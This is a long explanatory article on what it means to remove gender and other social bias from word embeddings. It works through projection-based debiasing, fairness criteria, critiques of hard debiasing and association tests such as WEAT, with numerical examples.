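# What counts as removing bias from a representation, and what each definition of bias can certify

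## Representations, bias measures and what a claim of removal asserts

Machine-learning systems compute with numbers, so a system that handles words, photographs or people must turn each one into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Search engines, translation systems and programs that sort job applications all use such lists. Programs learn the lists from human writing and records, so the lists also encode the associations in that material. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a standard example from word embeddings trained on news, in which subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" gives a result whose nearest occupation is "homemaker".

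Over the past decade, researchers have published many methods for removing this kind of bias, usually with evidence that the method works. That evidence always depends on a definition of bias, and an embedding can be unbiased under one definition and biased under another.

### From words to vectors

The simplest way to make a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for a word is to count the words that appear within four words on either side of it in a large body of text. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin use, "digital" has "data" nearby 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times. For "information", the counts are 3,982 and 3,325. Using just these two counts as coordinates makes each word a point in the plane, so "digital" is at (1683, 1670). Words with similar neighbours end up at nearby points.

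Real count vectors have tens of thousands of coordinates, nearly all zero. Word2vec, a widely used method, instead produces short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from words drawn at random, which pulls the word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of the random words. It then keeps the vectors and discards the classifier's predictions. Unlike the coordinates of count vectors, the coordinates of these vectors have no labels, so none can be identified by its label as the gender coordinate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that training on raw text cannot be relied on to produce a gender coordinate at all. In the idealised model they analyse, rotating the whole hidden space leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so coordinates that each hold one attribute explain the text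 no better than coordinates that blend several.

Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence. To get one vector for a whole text, a system often has to pool the vectors, for instance by averaging them or keeping only the last.

The *dot product* of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For "digital" and "information" it is 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325, about 12.3 million. It is large when both vectors have large values in the same places, but it also increases with the vectors' lengths, and frequent words have long vectors. The dot product of "digital" with itself is 5.6 million, so by this measure "digital" is more similar to "information" than to itself.

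*Cosine similarity* corrects this by dividing the dot product by the two lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions), and for "digital" and "information" it is 0.996. It still depends on which coordinates are included. "Cherry", at (8, 2) in the same two columns, has a cosine of 0.90 with "information", even though the words are not closely related. Adding a third column for the neighbour "pie", where "cherry" has 442 and "information" has 5, lowers the cosine to 0.018.

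*Projection* measures how far a vector extends along a chosen direction. For example, suppose the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an invented vector for "nurse" is (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so "nurse" extends 2 units along u. Subtracting that part, 2u = (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on u is zero. An early and influential debiasing method does this with a direction computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". If "captain" is at (−2, −1), removing its projection leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Both words now have zero projection on u, so this measure can't distinguish them, even though their vectors point in opposite directions.

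A *linear classifier* would separate them. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. It learns the weights and threshold from labelled examples. With weights (1, 0) and threshold 0, nurse scores 0.8 and captain scores −0.8. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns a score s into a probability, here 0.69 for nurse and 0.31 for captain. The boundary between the two classes is a straight line when there are two coordinates and a flat surface when there are more. Nonlinear classifiers can draw curved boundaries.

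### Groups, tasks and fairness criteria

The *protected attribute*, written Z, is the group membership that is not supposed to matter, such as gender or race. Two kinds of classifier take a representation as input. Researchers train a *probe* to predict Z so they can find out whether the representation contains information about it. A *downstream classifier* does the practical task, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography.

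*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses this split to sort bias measures. An *intrinsic* measure, such as a probe's success at predicting gender, needs only the representations and Z. An *extrinsic* measure needs the outputs of a model doing a task. A common one is the gap in true positive rates, such as the difference between the share of female surgeons the model labels "surgeon" and the share of male surgeons it labels "surgeon".

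Suppose a biography is represented by two coordinates. The first is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and 0 for women. A probe can recover gender perfectly from the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate makes gender unreadable only if men and women are equally common in both jobs. Klein (2026) reports in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women in a standard research dataset of biographies. Given equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, a probe that uses only the occupation coordinate, guessing "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse, is right 88% of the time.

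The same figures separate the two fairness criteria that come up most often, which Bansal (2022) defines in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be statistically independent of Z, so that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. *Equalized odds* requires independence among people with the same true label: equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. (A weaker relative, equality of opportunity, asks only for the former.)

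Take 100 surgeons, 85 of them men, and 100 nurses, 9 of them men, and count the label "surgeon" as the positive decision.

| | A classifier that is always right | A classifier that picks half the men and half the women, surgeons first |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled "surgeon" | 85 of 94 (90%) | 47 of 94 (50%) |
| Women labelled "surgeon" | 15 of 106 (14%) | 53 of 106 (50%) |
| True positive rate, men / women | 100% / 100% | 55% / 100% |
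| False positive rate, men / women | 0% / 0% | 0% / 42% |
| Demographic parity | fails | holds |
| Equalized odds | holds | fails |

Someone who calls either classifier fair, without saying by which criterion, has told the listener very little.

### What the word "debiased" leaves open

"This representation is debiased" has the same defect. It could mean that the words on some list have zero projection on a direction, that a probe of some type does no better than guessing, or that a hiring model built on the representation picks men and women at equal rates. A checkable claim would be that, for the people in this set of biographies, no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors better than a constant guess (a condition called linear guardedness). This claim specifies a definition of bias, the people it covers, who will use the vectors, and with what tools.

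The tools used to test for bias matter because someone else using the representation may have better ones. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that shrink the projection of word vectors on a gender direction. They write that the bias did fall substantially "according to the provided bias definition", but a classifier could still recover which words had leaned male or female before debiasing.

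In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran association tests on seven systems that turn sentences into vectors. Two tests that should agree, one pairing gender with maths versus art and the other with science versus art, gave very different significance levels on some of the systems. The researchers concluded that a result may not extend beyond the words and sentences in the test.

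Another question is whether anyone has tied the definition of bias to a harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about embeddings, and compares the harm that motivated each paper with what its technique measured or reduced. It uses an existing distinction between two kinds of harm. *Allocational* harms arise when a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly between groups. *Representational* harms arise when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others, or fails to recognise that it exists.

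The match was poor. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on system performance instead. Allocational harms were among the motivations for 21%, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce them. This mismatch was especially common in work on embeddings, where a paper would point to stereotypes in the vectors and suggest that they could affect a later application such as a résumé filter, but never test one. Papers also used "racial bias" to mean different things. Some used it for how text portrays people, as when names common among African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words. Others used it for how a system treats the people who write the text, as when a toxicity detector rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive.

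Five years later, little had changed. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years and judged that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of those, 61 offered only examples and 94 only a mathematical measure. Only three papers defined bias with explicit reference to the 2020 survey's advice. The sample is incomplete, since the search stopped at the first 250 results for two of the venues, but 82% leaves a lot of room for error. In a much smaller review, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) selected 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias and similarly found that the literature still poorly defines both the bias and the people it affects.

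Ghosh and Wilson's way of counting is debatable, because a formula is a definition. A proof of removal needs one, since nobody can prove a theorem about "harmful stereotypes". The 94 papers with a formula state what they measured, but they don't argue that a better score means less harm to somebody, and mathematical analysis of the representation can't establish that. The same review found that 151 of the 189 papers studied gender, and 138 of those treated it as strictly binary. When a method has a good record on "bias", the evidence therefore usually concerns bias between men and women.

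### Showing that bias is present, and showing that it is absent

A bias measure assigns a number to a representation or a model, with one value, usually zero, meaning "no bias". People use that number for two purposes, which have different requirements.

A high score is enough to show that bias is present, provided that high scores do not occur without bias, even if the measure misses a great deal of it. For a score of zero to show that bias is absent, every form of the bias in question must affect the score. A measure can meet the first condition and fail the second, as projection did with nurse and captain. Their scores of 2 and −2 before the edit reflected a real difference between the words, but after the edit both scores were zero even though a real difference remained.

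May and colleagues say that association tests can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. Several of the newer systems they tested, including the language model BERT, showed few significant associations. The researchers did not take this as evidence that the systems lacked bias, because developers had trained them on ordinary text with no explicit control for bias.

Better instruments of the same type do not solve the problem. One measure of bias in generated text gives a language model two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and compares how positive the two outputs are. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points out that even a flawless sentiment detector would miss patronising praise and dehumanising stories with a cheerful surface, so two outputs can be equally positive even if one expresses contempt for the group it describes.

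Klein shows that a perfect score does not guarantee a clean representation. In the biographies example, one coordinate, T, represents occupation and another, N, represents gender. One classifier scores people by T and another by T + 0.5N. The second gives male surgeons 1.5, female surgeons 1, male nurses 0.5 and female nurses 0. Both rank every surgeon above every nurse, so both are perfectly accurate, but only the second classifier's scores change when gender changes and occupation does not.

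Classifiers trained on a real language model's internal vectors can have similar accuracy but differ widely in how much their scores depend on gender. Klein trained 70 linear classifiers on such vectors to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, using data in which gender and occupation went together 90% of the time. On accuracy, 65 of them were statistically tied with the best. Klein then had another model rewrite the biographies, swapping only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Depending on which of the tied classifiers was used, the swap shifted the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the distance between a typical surgeon and a typical nurse. When the training data had no link between gender and occupation, most of the net shift disappeared.

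High scores also need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues object to the practice of relabeling a geometric quantity, usually a cosine, as a social concept without checking what drives it. Suppose one coordinate holds the attitude a text expresses and the other its topic, and two texts sit at (1, 10) and (−1, 10). Their attitudes are opposite, but their cosine is 0.98 because they share a much larger topic coordinate. So a high cosine between a group's name and a set of unpleasant words is evidence of prejudice only after researchers have ruled out other explanations, such as subject matter or style. They can check these explanations one at a time, but a claim that bias is absent has no finite list of things to check unless it defines bias narrowly enough to provide one.

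## Bias as a direction in the space, and what stays behind when it is removed

In an early definition of gender bias in embeddings, the direction of gender is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". A word's bias is its projection on that direction, which is positive if the word leans male, negative if it leans female, and zero if it leans neither way. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) built a debiasing method on this idea in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

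They worked with word2vec vectors of 300 numbers, trained on Google News articles, and scaled every vector to length 1, so a word with a positive projection is closer to "he" than to "she", and a word with zero projection is equally close to both. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protégé. To compare the projections with people's views, the researchers asked ten US crowd workers to judge whether each occupation carried a gender stereotype. The rank correlation between the judgements and the projections was 0.51, so the projection tracks stereotypes, but loosely.

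### Finding the direction and taking it out

A single pair of words is a noisy guide to gender, because words have other uses ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb). The method therefore combines ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. For each pair, it subtracts the pair's average from both words, which leaves only what distinguishes them. It then computes the first principal component of these remainders, which is the direction along which they vary most. The vector g, of length 1, denotes this direction.

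*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reports that g captures 60% of the variation between male and female words in the original vectors, and a little over 40% in vectors trained for the paper on other text. So even for the ten pairs that define g, much of the difference between the two words in a pair lies outside it.

The next step is to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and trained a linear classifier to find more of them. The classifier labelled 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases as gender-specific, and the method treats all the others as neutral.

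*Neutralise* removes the projection on g from each neutral word w and restores its length to 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

*Equalise* adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that they differ only in gender. It replaces the parts of the two vectors outside g with their average, ν, and then places the words at equal distances on either side of it:

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

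Without equalising, "babysit" could have zero projection on g and still be much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", because those two words also differ in other ways. But equalising also erases legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb meaning to exempt something from a new regulation. The researchers also offer a softer version that balances reducing bias against keeping the original similarities, but it removed less bias.

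For the main test, the program generated 150 word pairs that it scored as analogous to she–he, and ten crowd workers judged each pair. The share of pairs that a majority called stereotypical fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding gives "nurse" and the edited one gives "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

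### Confining gender to one coordinate during training

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar definition during training instead of editing finished vectors. It modifies GloVe, a method that fits word vectors so that their dot products match the logarithms of how often the words occur together. The modified version, GN-GloVe, adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises. The first concentrates gender in the last coordinate by pushing words that are male by definition away from words that are female by definition there. The second penalises neutral words if their remaining coordinates have any component along the average difference between male and female words. A user who wants no gender information can then drop the last coordinate.

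GN-GloVe reduces bias less than editing does under the he–she definition. The average absolute projection of occupation words onto the he–she direction was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe vectors edited by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. But GN-GloVe better preserved gender that is part of a word's meaning. In a test of which of four word pairs best matches he–she, GN-GloVe selected a pair like waiter–waitress over a stereotyped pair like doctor–nurse 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the edited vectors.

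Both methods also changed how a system built on the vectors behaved. Zhao and colleagues trained programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared their scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that reverse them. The gap was 30.2 points with GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with the edited vectors. The gender direction therefore affected the programs' scores, but about half of the gap remained after that direction was removed.

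### What zero projection guarantees

Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that after both edits, every neutral word is equally close to both members of any equalised pair. This is because a neutral word has no component along g and the two members of the pair differ only along g, so the dot product of the word with their difference is zero.

The guarantee covers only the listed words and pairs, so it depends on the quality of the lists. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the list of gender-specific words, which the method leaves alone, included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". In their test on strongly gendered analogies, the method with the original list preserved 80.0% of the biased analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. With a different rule for choosing which words to edit, the same projection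 preserved 36.7% of the biased analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which relates the edited vectors to the training text. Word2vec and GloVe both implicitly factorise a table M, whose entry M(w, x) records how strongly words w and x are associated in that text. Every word has a word vector and a *context vector*, which represents it as a neighbour of other words. The dot product of w's word vector and x's context vector approximates M(w, x).

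In their definition, a word w is unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if M(w, x) = M(w, y). "Door" is unbiased with respect to male–female if the text associates it equally strongly with both words. Now take a set of pairs and remove from every other word its projection on all the directions that the pair differences span. The theorem states that the table rebuilt from the edited vectors is unbiased for every pair in the set. Under the theorem's conditions, editing the vectors is thus equivalent to training on a corpus that was unbiased for those pairs to begin with. The proof has three steps:

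1. Write x_c and y_c for the context vectors of x and y. If the dot products reproduce M exactly, then M(w, x) = M(w, y) whenever w · (x_c − y_c) = 0.
2. If each context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same constant λ, then x_c − y_c = λ(x − y).
3. The edited w is at right angles to x − y, so w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y) = 0.

The 2016 procedure meets neither of the two conditions that users can choose to meet. It removes one principal component, but the theorem requires removing the whole span of the differences (up to ten directions for ten pairs). It also rescales the vectors to length 1, after which they may no longer reproduce M.

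The other two conditions concern the embedding itself. Step 2 rests on a lemma that the same researchers proved in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), which assumes that the vectors reproduce the table M without error. Vectors of 300 numbers can do that only if M has rank 300 or less, meaning that all its rows can be built from 300 of them by addition and scaling. Typical embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the rank of the table they factorise, so the equivalence is an idealisation for real embeddings. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) criticises the 2018 theory on these grounds.

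From this result Ethayarajh and colleagues derive their own bias measure, the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It is the dot product of a word's vector, at its original length, with a unit vector for gender, which they again compute as the first principal component of the pair differences. For a single pair (x, y), and under the theorem's conditions, a word2vec word's RIPA is proportional to

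log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. This formula needs only counts from the text, so a researcher can compare how gendered a word is in the corpus with how gendered it is in the embedding.

On Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were about as gendered in the embedding as in the text (0.119 against 0.125 on average). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values mean female. The researchers attribute this to training, which also pulls together words that share neighbours, even if they seldom appear together. The text figures depend on two estimated constants, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. RIPA can't measure what projection leaves behind, because removing a word's component along the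 gender vector sets its RIPA to zero.

### An example in three coordinates

Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. The first is gender, with positive values for male. The second is high for words that appear in text about looking after people, and the third for words in text about being in charge. "He" is at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "she" is at (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64), so their difference points along the first coordinate. Neutralising four occupations gives:

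| Word | Original vector | After removing gender and restoring length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
| boss | (0.6, 0.224, 0.768) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

As intended, the edit makes "nurse" equally similar to "she" and "he". Its cosine was 0.74 with "she" and 0.02 with "he", and now it is 0.48 with both. But the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" has only fallen from 0.97 to 0.96, and so has the cosine between "captain" and "boss". The closest pair with one word from each group, "receptionist" and "boss", has a cosine of 0.54. A program that sorts the four words into two clusters would therefore reproduce the original gender groups, with "nurse" and "receptionist" in one and "captain" and "boss" in the other.

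The theorem permits this because the definition of an unbiased corpus restricts only the entries that involve the defining words, and leaves the associations among neutral words free. If the context vectors equal the word vectors and we skip the rescaling, the rebuilt table has the same entry, 0.384, for "nurse" with "he" and with "she", but it has 0.61 for "nurse" with "receptionist" and 0 for "nurse" with "captain".

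Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem and called it *indirect bias*. In the news vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" are associated with women. They proposed measuring indirect bias as the share of two words' similarity that disappears after removing g from their vectors and restoring the vectors' lengths. For "receptionist" and "softball" the share was 67%, and after debiasing "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball".

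This measure has the same limits as the definition, because it counts anything that gender contributed to the other coordinates as legitimate similarity. For "nurse" and "receptionist" in the example, it gives (0.974 − 0.96)/0.974, or 1.5%, and it would give the same result even if the two words had similar second coordinates only because writers put women in caring roles.

### What Gonen and Goldberg found

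The 2016 paper gave only examples of improvement in indirect bias. Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg measured how much indirect bias remained in the edited news vectors and in GN-GloVe. They excluded the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, then labelled the rest male or female by the sign of their projection on he − she in the *original* vectors. They then tested whether the debiased vectors still reflected those labels.

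The clustering test used a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without seeing the labels. The classification test trained a nonlinear probe (a support vector machine, or SVM) on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests.

Their third test measured the share of a word's nearest neighbours that had leaned male or female before debiasing, and correlated that share with the word's original projection. A debiased "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours may still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

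| | News vectors, before | News vectors, after editing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| SVM recovers gender labels | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

They also repeated three tests of association between gender and stereotyped topics, which use their own definition of bias. They represented gender with first names, since the debiasing methods handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. All three associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings. The p-values for the edited news vectors were 0 for family and career, 0.00016 for arts and mathematics, and 0.0467 for arts and science. The corresponding values for GN-GloVe were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064.

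Arithmetic explains much of this. Removing g changes the dot product of two word vectors by the product of their projections on g. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the average size of this projection was 0.08 over 327 occupations. For a typical pair of occupations, the change is therefore about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, on a scale where identical words score 1, so nearly all words that were close before the edit are still close after it.

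Gonen and Goldberg argue that this is the part of the bias that matters. They regard analogies about "he" and "she" as "party tricks". They worry about a program that sorts résumés, learns from past decisions to prefer some male-leaning words, and extends that preference to other male-leaning words. The program can do this without using a pronoun. The SVM's success on 4,000 words it had not seen shows that the debiased vectors still contain enough information to make this possible.

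Counting biased neighbours would not be a safe replacement for projection. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that reduced the share of biased neighbours for the name "Molly" to zero by moving words such as "housewife" and "suffragist" out of its neighbourhood. But "Molly" stayed in a cluster of stereotypically female names, and the researchers think such clusters still pass bias between female-stereotyped professions.

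### Disputed meaning of the surviving clusters

The gender labels in these tests come from calculations on the original vectors, not from people, so the near-perfect scores before debiasing are unsurprising. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge that the original projection only approximates a word's social bias, and the correlation of 0.51 with crowd judgements suggests the approximation is rough.

The words with the most extreme projections are also an odd sample. For the news vectors, the top five on the female side include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding", which concern women by meaning rather than by stereotype and were missing from the list of gendered words. The top five on the male side include "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", which are common in sports reporting. A clustering program could separate many such words by topic.

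Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that their theorem never covered these cases. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" makes a word unbiased with respect to that pair, but not necessarily with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. A handful of pairs also doesn't capture all of gender. They suggest that this may be why the clusters remain. Their reply defends the theorem but not the 2016 method, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had listed reducing gender associations among neutral words as one of its goals.

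Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, defend cosine-based measures and offer two explanations for the clusters. The debiasing may have been incomplete and left some gender associations in the vectors, or the clusters may reflect relations unrelated to gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes. Because Gonen and Goldberg's tests can't distinguish between these explanations, Schröder and colleagues don't count the results as evidence against cosine measures.

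The tests show that the vectors still reveal which words leaned male, whatever the cause, so the objection goes too far if it disputes that. It does have force against the claim that the vectors still encode a *prejudice*, because in the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, a coordinate that held only occupation still predicted gender 88% of the time.

### Evidence for incomplete removal

If debiasing was incomplete, removing a better-chosen direction should break up the clusters. Du and Joseph (2020) tested this in *MDR Cluster-Debias*. They took the 1,000 words nearest to "he" and the 1,000 nearest to "she", computed the first principal component of all 2,000, and removed that instead of g. K-means clusters then matched the gender labels only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. However, they chose the direction using the same words they tested it on, which makes success easier.

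*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes one direction, the difference between the average vectors of female-leaning and male-leaning words, and tests on a separate set of words. After this single projection, the match between clusters and gender fell to 0.53%, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 100% means they match perfectly. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which learns the direction to remove, also reports a large fall after removing one direction, and a smaller one for the 2016 method. The k-means clusters therefore survived the original edit largely because g was the wrong direction for removing them.

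Removing directions works less well against nonlinear probes. After Du and Joseph's single projection, an SVM still recovered the labels 80% of the time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* also tested the method from *Null It Out* (2020), which removes many directions one after another. After 35 rounds, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the single projection did only slightly better against such networks.

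Du and Joseph suspected that the embedding has a curved structure that no flat projection can remove. When they transformed the vectors to flatten it before projecting, the SVM's accuracy fell to 51.8%. But in a pronoun task, the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences was 13.9 points, hardly better than the 2016 method's 14.4, and accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 80.9% to 68.5%. Much of the information that the transformation and projection destroyed was evidently useful for something other than gender.

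In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) built a version of the 2016 method that can remove curved structure. Like the original, it uses pairs of gendered words to identify what to remove. It did no better than the original on any of their bias tests, including those for indirect bias, and they conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. The result could also mean that the pairs contain too little information about how "nurse" resembles "receptionist" for any method, linear or not, to find that resemblance.

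### Separating gender from other kinds of meaning

None of these experiments tests whether the clusters reflect something other than gender. Removing whatever direction separates the labelled words will break up the clusters whether they came from prejudice or from a difference in topic, such as sports versus childcare. A better test is to change only the gender cues in the training text and train new vectors.

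Hall Maudslay and colleagues went through a corpus document by document and, with probability one half, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", as well as male and female first names of similar frequency. They took the gender labels from 23 other word pairs. The match between clusters and labels fell by 58% on a large news corpus and by 39% on Wikipedia. Swapping only the gendered words did not break up the clusters, even though it produces a corpus close to the unbiased one in the projection theorem.

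The swaps left topics and occupations where they were, so the fall in clustering must come from the gender cues. Relations other than gender therefore cannot explain all of the original clusters. They may explain some of the clustering that remained after the swaps, when an SVM still recovered 88.9% of the labels on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues do not think this figure should necessarily fall to the level that would indicate zero bias. "Engineer" and "car" may both lean male, but they also appear near each other for reasons unrelated to gender.

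George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, make the same point about clustering tests in general. A word's ordinary meaning partly predicts its stereotype, so nobody knows how scattered the words should be in an unbiased embedding. They therefore test for specific stereotypes, such as a link between stereotypically masculine adjectives and stereotypically masculine professions. To assess their debiasing method where such links are strong, they also added 32,000 sentences to a web corpus, each of the form "she is an [adjective] [noun]" or "he is an [adjective] [noun]". They made up the 20 adjectives and 20 nouns, so the words had no other meaning. Half of each set appeared three times as often with "she" as with "he", and the reverse was true for the other half.

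Among sentences with the same pronoun, "she" or "he", the adjective carries no information about the noun. But over the whole set, a female-leaning adjective appears 100 times with each female-leaning noun and 60 times with each male-leaning one. The link between adjectives and nouns therefore comes entirely from gender. In GloVe vectors trained on this corpus, the association score between matching adjectives and nouns was 1.998 out of a maximum of 2.

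Vectors like these would allow a direct test of the disputed readings. One could remove g from them and cluster the made-up words. Any remaining clusters would have to come from gender, because the words have nothing else in common. If removing g did not break up the clusters but removing a direction computed from other made-up words did, the cause would be incomplete removal. If removing g scattered the made-up words but real occupations stayed clustered, the case that relations other than gender explain the occupation clusters would be much stronger.

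## Association scores, and when a score of zero means no bias

An association score measures which of two lists of words, such as male words and female words, a word is closer to, whereas projection compares the word with a single direction. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It is modelled on a psychological experiment called the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. They are much quicker at labelling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of a mental association. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of speed.

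### How WEAT works

The test needs four lists. Two contain *target words*, X and Y, such as eight words for mathematics and eight for the arts. The other two contain *attribute words*, A and B, such as eight male words ("he", "son") and eight female ones ("she", "daughter"). The *word score* of a target word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

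s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w is closer to the male list. The *effect size* then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean word score in X − mean word score in Y) / (standard deviation of the word scores in X and Y together)

Suppose two mathematics words score 0.3 and 0.1, and two arts words score −0.1 and −0.3. The means are 0.2 and −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.224, and d is 0.4/0.224, or 1.79.

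The p-value comes from a *permutation test*, which pools the target words and divides them into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original two lists do. Four words can be divided in six ways, and sixteen words in 12,870.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on web text. Flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41), and male names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than female names were (1.81). Across 50 US occupations, a variant of the word score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women, so word scores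 do reflect real differences between occupations. The researchers warn that their effect sizes and p-values can't be interpreted as they would be in psychology, because the test's "subjects" are words, not people.

WEAT was designed to show that bias is present. Researchers later used it to rank embeddings and judge debiasing methods, which also requires the score to measure how much bias there is.

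### Two requirements for a score

For this second use, Schröder and colleagues define a word that ought to be neutral as biased if its average cosine with one group's attribute words is higher than with another group's. A set of words is biased if any word in it is, so a male-leaning word can't cancel out a female-leaning one.

A score is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it takes its "no bias" value exactly when every word in the set is equally close to all the groups. It is *magnitude-comparable* if the highest and lowest values it can reach, for a set of a given size, don't depend on the attribute words. Otherwise a score of 0.2 could be extreme in one embedding and mild in another. Magnitude-comparability is only a minimum requirement, because two scales with the same end points can still differ in between.

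WEAT's word score is trustworthy, because a difference is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. It is not comparable. Scale the attribute vectors to length 1 and write â and b̂ for the averages of the two lists. Then

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The cosine is at most 1, so the highest possible score is the distance between the two averages. If one list contains only "he" and the other only "she", that limit is 0.2 when the cosine between the two words is 0.98, and 1 when it is 0.5.

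In *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) report that this distance ranges from 0.198 to 5.206 across ten language models. The upper figure can't be a limit on the word score, because averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The researchers presumably measured vectors they had not rescaled to length 1, so the range overstates how much the limit varies. The theorem doesn't depend on these measurements.

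The effect size has the opposite properties. Let D be the gap between the mean scores of X and Y, and let V be the average variance within the two lists. The variance of all the scores together is V + D²/4, so

d = D / √(V + D²/4)

The denominator is never smaller than half of D, so d always lies between −2 and 2, and scores for different attribute words can be compared. But d measures the gap only relative to the spread within each list, so it isn't trustworthy.

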